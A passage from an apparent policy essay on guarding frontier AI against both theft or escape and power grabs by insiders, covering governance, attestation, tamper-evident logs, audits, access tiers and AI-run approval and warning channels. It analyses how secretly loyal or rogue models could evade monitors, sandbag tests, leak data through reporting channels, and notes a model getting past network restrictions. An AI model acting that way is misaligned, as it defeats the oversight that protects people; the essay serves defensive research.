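But this majority depends on a single seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses that director or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and refer it to a vote of employees. If the employees sided with the committee, the trust could count on only three of the seven directors. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on this committee. Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual requirement that the committee be independent, according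 to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A vacancy can have the same effect. One of the trust's board seats was empty in October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by others. Under the rules in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how somebody might dissolve the trust.

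Employees could use their vote to protect the trust from the founders. But OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023. A company that replaces staff with AI systems also has fewer employees who can vote, and its leaders decide who stays. Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI can do their jobs.

The trust's power over a single dangerous decision is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on a question such as whether to release a dangerous model. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped select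 the first ones.

A founder who wanted to use an unlogged helpful-only model for a weekend wouldn't need a shareholder vote, and the trustees might never hear about it. The board's safety and risk committee is better placed to find out, and the trust elected both directors on it. They would still need a source of information that management doesn't control. Anthropic's structure is a strong defence against pressure from investors, but it works slowly against the founders and depends on what they choose to disclose.

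### Records that leaders can't erase

Attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the code it is running, can provide some of this information. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to be able to send these reports to remote parties, mainly so that people who supply data can check where it is going. A regulator with a list of the company's chips could use the same feature to request a report from each one every hour. A hidden server would then result in a missing or unfamiliar report.

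The list has to be complete, and the chips have to keep their signing keys secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how countries could check one another's AI projects, warns that someone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip report a false location. It also warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a state with large resources. A company executive probably has fewer resources than a state but much easier access to the machines.

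Attestation also doesn't prove that a job had an honest purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an outside verifier could re-run some of a data centre's declared jobs and compare the results. If the verifier re-runs 1 per cent of jobs at random and a faction has disguised 50, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

With 200 disguised jobs, the chance rises to 87 per cent. But the verifier needs the model, the data and the code in a data centre that both sides trust. That creates another copy of the weights that thieves can target.

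Sending out full usage logs would reveal even more. Logs can contain research secrets and details of security flaws the model has found. A competitor could train its own model on the model's logged answers, and a rogue model could study the logs to learn which actions raise alarms.

A company can avoid most of this by sending out only hashes. Every hour, the logging system computes a hash of the latest records together with the previous hash, and sends the 32-byte result to several outsiders. A year of hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes. If the system adds a random value to each hour's records before hashing them, the hashes reveal nothing useful about the records. If an executive later deletes an embarrassing request, the log no longer matches the hashes, and the executive can't take back the copies outsiders already hold.

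The outsiders can't read the log from its hashes, so they need a legal right to open it when they suspect misuse. They also need assurance that the log was complete. Attestation can help by showing that the approved logging software was running.

### Auditors with deep access

Logs won't show a secret loyalty that somebody trained into a model before logging began. Forethought recommends alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. The auditors would see the model's internal workings and its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, the programs that generated the data, and the full history of changes to the code. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are much easier to spot in these records than in the finished model's answers.

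Auditors with this access become insiders too. If each of ten auditors has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. The company could let them work only inside the weight enclave, using signed tools, and take out only their findings. This would protect the weights, but management would control which tools the auditors may use and could refuse one that might expose a secret loyalty in the model, so someone outside management has to settle such disputes. A model could also use the audit plans to help it pass, so they should stay out of its training data and off any server its agents can read.

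Leaders might show the auditors one model and use another. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The technique could also confirm that the auditors are testing the weights the company has deployed.

Current outside reviews, such as METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, are much more limited. If a company refuses full access, Forethought proposes a deeper internal audit alongside a more limited external one. That makes sense for finding a loyalty that a junior employee planted, but the internal auditors work for the company's leaders and may not be free to accuse them.

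If one company moves far ahead, even willing outside auditors may not know the latest techniques for hiding a loyalty in an AI system. The company could use its own AI systems for the audit, but those systems might share the loyalty they are supposed to find.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can notice things that no audit covers, such as a group of servers that nobody will explain. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, because these methods have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe. Both proposals depend on human witnesses, and there will be fewer of them if a leader automates the company's work.

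A dishonest employee might use a channel for reporting misconduct to tell a spy how the company guards its weights, then claim protection as a whistleblower. A rogue model with a stolen login might send a false report to get a strict head of security suspended. A company can reduce these risks by allowing reports to describe events but not to include weights, code or passwords, and by having investigators examine the evidence on its premises.

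Companies need to be able to punish real leaks, but their leaders can also use an accusation of leaking to justify dismissing a critic. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which has happened. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three replied a week later in an open letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

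OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reason.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers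 also fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it against people it found inconvenient. The case does show how much of the process one company can control, though it isn't evidence of an attempted power grab. OpenAI invited the auditor, wrote the policy on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. An employee who gets an awkward question from an auditor has to consider all of this before answering.

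A developer could separate some of these powers without making its weights easier to steal. Before an audit starts, the company and the auditor could agree in writing what staff may discuss. If management suspected an employee of leaking, it could suspend their access immediately, while an independent committee decided whether to fire them. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their request doesn't bind the company.

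### Government as protector and threat

A government can provide security that a developer can't provide for itself. For example, a security service may know about an applicant's links to a foreign agency that don't appear in the applicant's public record. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5, and suggest that the state might have to help through classified contracts, information sharing, or new legal powers.

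This help would also give the state's leaders some control over who can reach the weights. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. He considers mature democracies fairly robust against military coups but less so against executive ones, and cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples of democratic decline.

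If a president's agencies decide who may become a custodian, the president could fill those posts the same way as court seats. Requiring a second custodian's approval would then give little protection, because both custodians would owe their positions to the president. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the coup plotters include the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking systems. They break into the AI system that advises the armed forces and make it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support.

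The scenario relies on a theory Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that a minority can win if everyone else believes it already has, because soldiers want to be on the winning side. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of military AI systems might be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a crisis. This complicates the advice to buy military AI from several suppliers. With ten equal suppliers, one disloyal supplier would provide that 10 per cent, so the other systems would have to be ready to resist.

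A country could let its security service vet custodians without letting it choose them. The service would report what it had found, the company would decide whom to appoint, and a rejected candidate could appeal to a court. A legislative committee with members from all the main parties could check for a pattern in the rejections. But this arrangement would let more people see sensitive personal files, which a foreign spy could use to find employees to blackmail.

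Developers may also need protection from the government. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a 27 August 2026 ruling by a federal court in California that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. The ruling shows that an agency can misuse its security powers against an AI company and that a court can overturn the result. But a court usually acts after the damage has begun, whereas someone who holds part of a key can refuse to use it when asked. If the state holds part of a developer's key, a court or a cross-party committee would be a safer holder than an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

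## How many people should have access

Outside auditors and key holders help restrain a company's leaders, but each is also one more person a spy could bribe. The same conflict arises in deciding who may use the models. Security practice is to limit how many people have access, which leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer staff for a foreign agent or a rogue model to deceive. But guarding against a power grab requires giving enough people access that no small group has capabilities everyone else lacks.

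Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year of giving it away, through a bribe, a threat or a mistake. The chance that at least one person does so is about 2 per cent if 20 people have access, and about 86 per cent if 2,000 do. A security team would therefore limit access to 20 people. But if those 20 are the company's leaders and a few aides, and the model is better than any human at hacking or political strategy, nobody else would have a comparable tool to oppose them with.

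### Coup risk and proliferation risk

Forethought weighs the risk of a coup against proliferation risk, the danger that terrorists, criminals or hostile states will obtain a capability. Both risks depend on who has the capability. The table shows how this reasoning applies to a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as weapons design.

| Who has the capability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
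|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, if nobody can get around the safeguards | Low |
| One actor | Very high | Low, if that actor's security is good |
| Several trusted actors | Much lower, because they can check one another | Somewhat higher |
| Everyone | Lowest | High |

"No one" means the model refuses everyone, including the company's leaders. This is safe only while the refusals hold. If one executive can obtain a helpful-only version, the company moves from the first row to the second, possibly without anyone else knowing.

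Giving several actors access instead of one reduces coup risk only if the actors are independent. Five agencies whose heads the president can dismiss, or five teams under one chief executive, may act as one in a crisis. Each new holder raises proliferation risk, whether or not it is independent. Adding a sixth agency under the same president would therefore give spies another target while doing very little to protect against a coup by the president.

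Forethought thinks most capabilities are safe to make public, but it gives separate advice for four that matter in a coup. It recommends that few people have military capabilities and that several government bodies oversee them. It says a private company shouldn't research weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises the work, and a government project needs oversight from both the legislature and the executive. The same oversight should apply to a factory that makes ordinary drones but could quickly switch to armed ones.

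Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who secure AI companies, armed forces and the bodies that oversee AI developers. Once they have fixed the worst flaws, more defenders should get access. But finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so Forethought wants several parties to monitor the defenders in case one of them keeps a flaw secret for later use.

A group with much better systems for AI research than anyone else could plant a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect. Forethought therefore wants employees from several teams, outside auditors and government testing institutes to have access to the strongest research models. It also wants no team or group of executives to have far more computing power than the others, because that could produce the same advantage.

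Forethought's advice is most permissive for strategic skills such as forecasting, political planning and persuasion. It would make these public wherever possible, because one side's advantage shrinks if its opponents can use the same skills. If a developer holds them back, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives, or at least be able to monitor how others use them. Even with equal access, though, a candidate who can afford a million agents has a large advantage over one who can afford a thousand.

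### Sharing weights, use or knowledge

A developer can give others the weights, let them use the model through a monitored interface, or tell them what the model can do. These options differ greatly in how much they help against a power grab and how much they weaken security.

| What others get | Effect on a power grab | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Gives them a model that the developer can't switch off | Adds another site to defend and a copy whose safeguards they could remove |
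| Use through an interface | Gives them the same abilities for as long as the developer allows | Adds no copy of the weights, but adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse |
| Knowledge of its abilities | Gives them a warning and time to respond | Adds little risk, though it tells thieves what is worth stealing |

Letting more people use a model resolves much of the conflict, because they don't need to be able to copy it. A developer could give accounts to 50 outside organisations while cutting the number of employees who can reach the weights from 30 to five. This would better protect the model against theft and escape while weakening the developer's monopoly on its abilities. The added users would give a rogue model more people to manipulate, but none of them could hand over its weights.

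However, the developer can still withdraw the accounts. If its leaders attempted a coup, they would presumably start by cutting off anyone likely to resist. A contract that forbids this would help only if a court could enforce it in time. A stronger arrangement would put a second copy of the weights in an enclave run by an independent operator, on chips that prevent the operator from reading the weights. The outside users would then keep their access even if the developer withdrew their accounts, but there would be a second site to guard.

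Shared use also fails if the model has a secret loyalty. Forethought points out that such a model could help its master fully while deliberately giving everyone else worse work and misleading advice. If the model were secretly loyal to a chief executive, a legislature using the same model would get less help from it. The outsiders should therefore include people who can audit the model as well as use it.

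New users could distil the model, creating a copy with no monitoring and no owner who could switch it off, or they could use the model to attack someone. Identity checks, logs and quotas reduce both risks, but a quota tight enough to prevent distillation may leave an honest organisation with too little capacity to match the developer. Some capabilities, such as designing a pandemic virus, would be too dangerous to share even with these controls. For these, a developer can share only knowledge of the capability and oversight of its use.

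Sharing knowledge is the least burdensome option. Forethought wants developers to disclose the abilities of models they use only internally, and who is using how much computing power for what. In April 2025, when it proposed this, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 now requires some of this disclosure. But a regulator who learns that a company has a model with superhuman hacking ability still can't match that ability. The regulator may also be misled, because Forethought warns that leaders could order a secretly loyal model to do badly on its tests.

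### Claude Mythos

Anthropic was close to being the single actor in Forethought's comparison for the six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic ruled out a general release because releasing the model would speed up attacks on that software.

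Anthropic instead gave access to a group of organisations that secure critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers could use the model but did not receive the weights. This approach is close to Forethought's advice on hacking capabilities.

The restriction failed on the day of the announcement, when a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They used it regularly for the next two weeks, though reportedly not for hacking. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reported that information from an earlier leak at another company also helped the group. Anthropic said it had no evidence that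 the access went beyond a supplier's systems, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's later account of contractors who used Mythos Preview without the bioweapon filters may describe the same breach.

The breach supports arguments for both narrower and wider access. A security team could conclude that even a short list of partners was too long, since each organisation brings its own suppliers and contractors. But the leak also shows that a short list doesn't always keep outsiders out, and that it may exclude regulators and hospitals while a group of curious strangers gets in.

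In June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that send requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the hacking filters removed. The filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions, so for most work, including political strategy, the public had nearly the same model as the partners. Anthropic therefore restricted hacking and biology capabilities but shared strategic capabilities widely, much as Forethought recommends.

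PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled access to both models on 12 June in response to a US government export control directive. A directive like this can stop customers from using a model without removing it from the developer's computers. If the developer's staff keep using the model, the directive brings the capability closer to being held by a single actor, even if its only purpose is security.

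Two weeks later, the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. An unnamed source quoted in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access for 100+ trusted organisations* (2026) said there were more than 100, including many of the country's largest companies. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that the public model remained blocked. That model had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed unavailable for a few more days. The White House had cleared both by 1 July, according to Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*.

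Knowledge of the model's abilities also became less widely shared. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote in September that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Losing an independent tester matters more when a model is restricted, because few other outsiders can examine it.

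Access to the model itself has since widened. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October, all including Mythos. The table gives the current rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents and malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days is the target |
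| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks is the target, though reviews now take longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | In depth, together with the US government |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID. For the upper two tiers, organisations must run background checks and use only devices they control. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access for all its users until it complies. The limits keep each organisation's user list short but don't cap the total number of users, so Anthropic can add independent organisations without letting any one of them become careless.

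Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default, but some customers with an existing exemption can have no records kept. This protects their secrets, but it would leave investigators with little to examine if one of these customers joined a plot.

Anthropic also shares the results of the model's work with people who can't direct it. A security firm can apply to use Mythos for its customers if the customers receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have checked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a similar product, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. A hospital can use such a service to protect itself without gaining the ability to attack anyone.

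Restricting access to Mythos can still make a power grab easier. People who have it can search for flaws in systems whose owners have no comparable tool. A small group inside the developer, an approved customer or a government could disrupt communications or state networks with fewer accomplices than it once needed. Whoever controls access also decides which institutions can use Mythos to prepare for such an attack. Anthropic sets the criteria, and it can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The government helps review the top tier, so an organization that wanted to test the government's own critical systems might need the government's approval first.

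The case for restricting access is that a public release would give attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and finding a flaw usually takes less time than repairing it everywhere. Withdrawing the model later would not undo the harm. Giving defenders access first also reduces the risk of a coup, because plotters with an exclusive hacking model gain little from attacking networks whose owners have already used a similar model to repair them.

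This case is convincing for hacking if the early users include institutions able to resist both the company and the government. Verified security teams in the US public sector can now use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Whether this meets the condition depends partly on whether those teams work only for agencies under the president or also for Congress, the courts and state election offices. Published criteria for access and a right of appeal to an independent body would reduce the power of whoever controls the list of approved users.

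Competition also limits the danger. On a test of simulated attacks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 76 per cent, although the two companies' models faced different tasks. That gap is small enough that Anthropic is unlikely to have a monopoly for long. It may have a larger lead with Model 2, its unreleased internal system. So far, outsiders have learned some things about that model but have not been able to use it.

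### Secrecy about methods

Even a developer that lets many people use its models will want to keep its training methods secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years ahead could match a rival's model with about an eighth of the computing power.

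Insights are much harder to protect than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation. A one-page description of a method is about three kilobytes, so an enclave with an outbound limit of 100 kilobytes a second would let it through in about 0.03 seconds. An employee could also memorize it.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts consulted considered many of the methods that exploit people highly feasible even for weak attackers. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person knows only the part they need. The divisions become stricter as the five proposed security levels rise, and fewer people have complete knowledge. Staff at the top two levels might have to accept intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

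These rules also make it harder for colleagues to notice misuse. Suppose that only people who know both what data a project uses and who ordered it could recognise it as suspicious, and that each of them has a 2 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the problem and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the method to a spy. Cutting their number from 200 to ten would reduce the risk of a leak from about 18 per cent to 1 per cent, but it would also reduce the chance that at least one of them reports the problem from about 98 per cent to 18 per cent.

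Compartments make some insider plots harder. Three engineers who know only their own part of the training process would struggle to plant a loyalty in the model that survives the rest of training. But senior executives can usually see into every compartment, and so can an AI agent that works for every team, unless the company applies the same divisions to it. Compartments therefore do least to restrict the people and systems that a developer has most reason to worry about.

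A developer can recover some of the lost oversight by letting more people know what a project is for than how it works. A review group with members from outside management could see each project's purpose, sponsor and use of computing power without learning the method. It could ask why a project with three staff and no stated product was using a tenth of the company's chips. In addition to ordinary whistleblower protection, employees bound by strict secrecy would need permission to take concerns to someone cleared to hear the details.

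This approach doesn't work well for secret loyalties, because the method itself may contain the evidence. Auditors would have to see the method, which would put them among the few people with complete knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights to protect. A developer could therefore guard methods that make models more capable while sharing most methods for auditing models, though a plotter could study the shared methods to learn what to avoid.

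### One site or one project

The highest security levels for both weights and insights also require isolated facilities. One such facility is cheaper to build than ten. A single site has one perimeter, one set of guards and fewer custodians to vet. If a rogue model takes control of some of the machines, staff have only one network to disconnect and one power supply to cut.

A single site is also easier to seize. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, according to Forethought. A group that took over the only building with frontier models would have exclusive access to them. If three sites belonged to three independent organisations, the plotters would have to capture all of them or face opponents with comparable AI.

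Who controls the data centres matters more than how far apart they are. Ten data centres under one director give no protection against that director, who can command all ten from the same office. A single site would be hard to misuse if its machines needed daily permission to run from key holders in other institutions. If soldiers occupied the building, the models would stop within a day unless the key holders cooperated. Legitimate work would also stop if the key holders were unreachable, so the system would need enough of them to keep running without one or two.

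A single national AI project raises the same problem on a larger scale. A US congressional commission has called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought acknowledges that merging the leading developers could improve security against foreign spies and against models copying themselves out. The merger could also reduce the competition that tempts companies to cut corners, and leave more money for safety research.

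If a country had only one AI developer, that developer might gain a lead of several years, which would make its models too advanced for outside auditors to check. Separate developers can have their systems monitor one another in important settings, but this country would depend on a single developer for all its AI systems, including those in its armed forces. The developer would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best capabilities. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of such a project has a secret loyalty built into every later model, and robots running those models eventually surround the White House.

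Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the models. Courts and legislative committees would oversee the project, and no official could run it alone. This would keep the weights in few places while spreading their use, though the sellers would all depend on one project for their next model.

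Allied governments could share control too. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. An ally with a veto over an AI project would be in a similarly weak position unless it also held part of the key or had its own frontier model.

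## Giving security work and reporting channels to AI systems

Preventing AI escape and preventing power grabs require different decisions about how far a developer should trust AI models as part of its own defences, just as they do about who can change security controls and how many people should have access.

AI systems are attractive for security work because they don't take bribes or tire of reading approval requests. But a system needs privileged access to do this work, and it may be the same system that the security is supposed to contain. Replacing people with AI also removes staff who might have refused an improper order or told an outsider about it.

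### Administrators and reviewers

AI already does most of OpenAI's monitoring, and Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become part of code review and security monitoring at frontier developers generally. They warn that this gives attackers more places to try to get in. One such place is the AI-based evaluator, a model that scores another model's work during training. Anyone who corrupts the evaluator can influence what the next model learns.

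Administration is the most dangerous work to give an AI system, because an administrator can change everyone else's permissions. Pistillo and colleagues mention Terry Childs, a network engineer who in 2008 refused to give San Francisco the passwords to the city's fibre-optic network. The city had Childs arrested, and Childs eventually gave the passwords to the mayor. A model can't be arrested, so a company that appoints an AI administrator needs a way for people to regain control without the model's cooperation, such as master credentials kept offline.

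Reviewers and monitors have less power, but their work gives them information about what the defenders look for. Robert Hanssen, another of the memo's examples, had access to the FBI's counterintelligence data while spying for Moscow. A model that monitors other models would similarly have access to information about which behaviour raises an alarm. Letting such a model raise alarms is safer than letting it dismiss them, because a compromised monitor that can dismiss alarms can hide what other monitors have found. If it can only raise alarms, it will waste people's time or stay silent.

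AI reviewers could relieve the bottleneck in checking code before it enters a weight enclave, since they can read every line. They are least reliable when the same model wrote the code, because it will tend to miss its own mistakes. If the model planted a flaw deliberately, its review can't be relied on to reveal it.

Replacing staff with AI systems could also make a power grab easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity. Planting a secret loyalty in the next model may not break any law, so the system will do it when told to. A human engineer might have refused, resigned or gone to a regulator.

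Developers can try to train this reluctance into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, says Claude should refuse to help with a power grab, as a soldier or an official might. Forethought likewise wants models that do AI research to refuse to plant secret loyalties or get around security.

A well-trained model might refuse more reliably than an employee, since it has no salary to lose. But a leader who wants a thousand employees to comply has to win over or replace many of them, while changing one set of weights is enough to make a thousand copies of a model comply. Even that change may be unnecessary if a helpful-only version is available.

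### Who approves a copy of the weights

Consider a request to copy a model's full weights to a second cluster, supposedly for a recovery test. The explanation is false, and the company requires two approvals. If each approver wrongly accepts a fraction p of false requests, the chance that both accept this one is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones.

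The table assumes every approver, human or AI, accepts 10 per cent of false requests. It sets ρ at 0.2 for two people, who may have similar habits and read the same explanation. For a person and a model, whose weaknesses differ more, ρ is 0.1, and for two copies of one model it is 0.9. These values are illustrative.

| Approvers | A hacker using a stolen account | A rogue copy of the approving model | A leader who controls the model's instructions |
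|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.8% | 2.8% | 25% |
| One person and one model | 1.9% | 10% | 50% |
| Two copies of one model | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |

A pair made up of one person and one model does slightly better against the hacker than two people, because a trick that works on a person may not work on a model. This is a reason to involve AI in approvals.

The third column shows the worst case, in which the approving model has the same hidden aim as the copy making the request and always helps it. Only the human in the mixed pair can then stop the request, and two copies offer no protection. In the last column, the two people work for the leader, and each complies half the time. The leader can rewrite the model's instructions, so the leader's chance of success doubles each time the company replaces a person with a model.

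Two copies of a model cannot reliably check each other because they have the same weights. Chance or a different prompt can still lead them to different decisions, but every copy shares any blind spot or secret loyalty that came from training. Asking the model ten times and taking the majority answer removes some random errors but not the ones from training. A rogue copy can also predict unusually well what will persuade the other.

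Two models with different names may not be independent. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. A model from another company would be a better second approver, provided the requester can't reach the machine it runs on and somebody outside the requester's control sets its instructions. The two models would still make some of the same errors, because developers train on much of the same public text.

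A company could also keep both human approvers and add a model that can only veto. If the model's mistakes are independent of theirs, the chance of accepting the hacker's request falls from 2.8 to 0.28 per cent. However, people who see that the model has found nothing wrong may check less carefully. If each of them then accepts 30 per cent of false requests, the chance rises to 1.3 per cent. If the model is also rogue and never vetoes its own copy, the chance rises to 13 per cent, nearly five times higher than with no model. The company can prevent most of this increase by hiding the model's verdict until both people have recorded their decisions.

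### Reporting as a safeguard and as a leak

If a leader has replaced most of the staff with AI systems, those systems may be the only witnesses to a coup plot. Forethought therefore recommends configuring them to alert independent parties whenever someone asks for help with a coup, a practice it calls AI whistleblowing.

Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the misaligned behaviours that could make a model an insider risk. They define it as an attempt to report information covertly, without telling the model's developer or the organisation using it. If a model inside a government agency covertly sent classified material to an unauthorised recipient, it would have made an unauthorised disclosure, whatever its reasons. The agency would call it a leak if the recipient was a journalist.

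The disagreement is partly about definitions. Forethought means an alert that somebody set up beforehand, and an authorised alert to a cleared recipient would not be a leak under the government's rules. But the alert protects against leaders only if they can't block it, which means it has to leave the organisation without their approval. A misaligned model could use the same route to send out secrets or to discredit the person about to shut it down.

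A deceived model could do the same harm with no bad motive. An intruder who wanted a company's plans could stage a fake conspiracy for the company's model to find, then wait for the model to send the evidence to an outsider whose account the intruder had already broken into. A model doesn't need a hidden goal to send things where its developer doesn't want them. The OpenAI model was following a benchmark's instructions when it spent an hour getting past network restrictions to post its results in public.

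Forethought acknowledges that models may struggle to recognise a coup. Some preparations look like lobbying, and the pattern may appear only over many sessions. The law may not settle the matter, because in a real constitutional crisis each side is likely to accuse the other of a coup. A test team's exercise in planting a secret loyalty would also look to a model much like a real attempt to plant one.

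Real plots are so rare that even an accurate model would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a company's models handle a million internal requests a day and wrongly flag one harmless request in 100,000. That produces ten false alarms a day, or 36,500 in ten years. If one real plot in that time sets off 50 alarms, reviewers will see about 730 false alarms for every real one.

### A narrow channel for warnings

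A developer could keep the warning and remove most of the opportunity for leaks by restricting what the model can send and to whom. One version might work as follows:

1. The company and a regulator agree on two fixed recipients, such as a committee of independent directors and an office of the legislature. The model can't add or choose recipients.
2. A model that suspects a plot selects one of eight categories, such as "request to plant a loyalty" or "request to disable logs". It can't write any text of its own.
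3. The logging server adds the job number, the time and a hash of the relevant record. It sends all reports in one batch at midnight, so that their timing carries no information.
4. Reviewers whom the company's leaders can't dismiss use the job number to find the full record, which they read on the company's premises.

A choice among eight categories carries three bits, so if the company allows ten reports a day, its models can send 30 bits a day this way. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits and would take more than 700 million years to smuggle out. Small secrets are harder to protect, since a 256-bit encryption key would take only nine days, or somewhat less if the model also encoded information in its choice of which jobs to report. The model would need an accomplice among the recipients to decode the key, and reviewers might notice that the reports made no sense.

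The design works much better against leaks than against plots. A model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive won't report the chief executive, and a helpful-only version may not be trained to report anyone. A separate monitoring model could report instead, but it may have the same loyalty if it comes from the same company. Leaders could also run a model on servers that aren't connected to the channel, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice without regular attestation reports from every chip.

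If a reporting channel accepts ten reports a day, a rogue model could fill it with false alarms and delay a genuine warning. Raising the limit would let more reports through but leave reviewers less time for each. A model could also mislead reviewers by reporting true events selectively. If it reported every minor breach by a strict head of security and none by anyone else, reviewers might suspect the wrong person.

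Even if the recipients don't answer to the same person, each one learns when the company is under suspicion, and a hostile government would value that information. Reviewers also need time to read the reports. Reading a midnight batch the next morning is soon enough to catch a loyalty that takes months to plant, but it could be too late to stop a coup that takes one night.

Honest employees would also change their behaviour. A researcher who studies how coups happen, or who wants to know whether an order is legal, may avoid asking a model that could report the question. The company can reduce this effect by publishing the eight categories and telling staff how reviewers handle false alarms, but a plotter would read the same list and word requests to avoid those categories.

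### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

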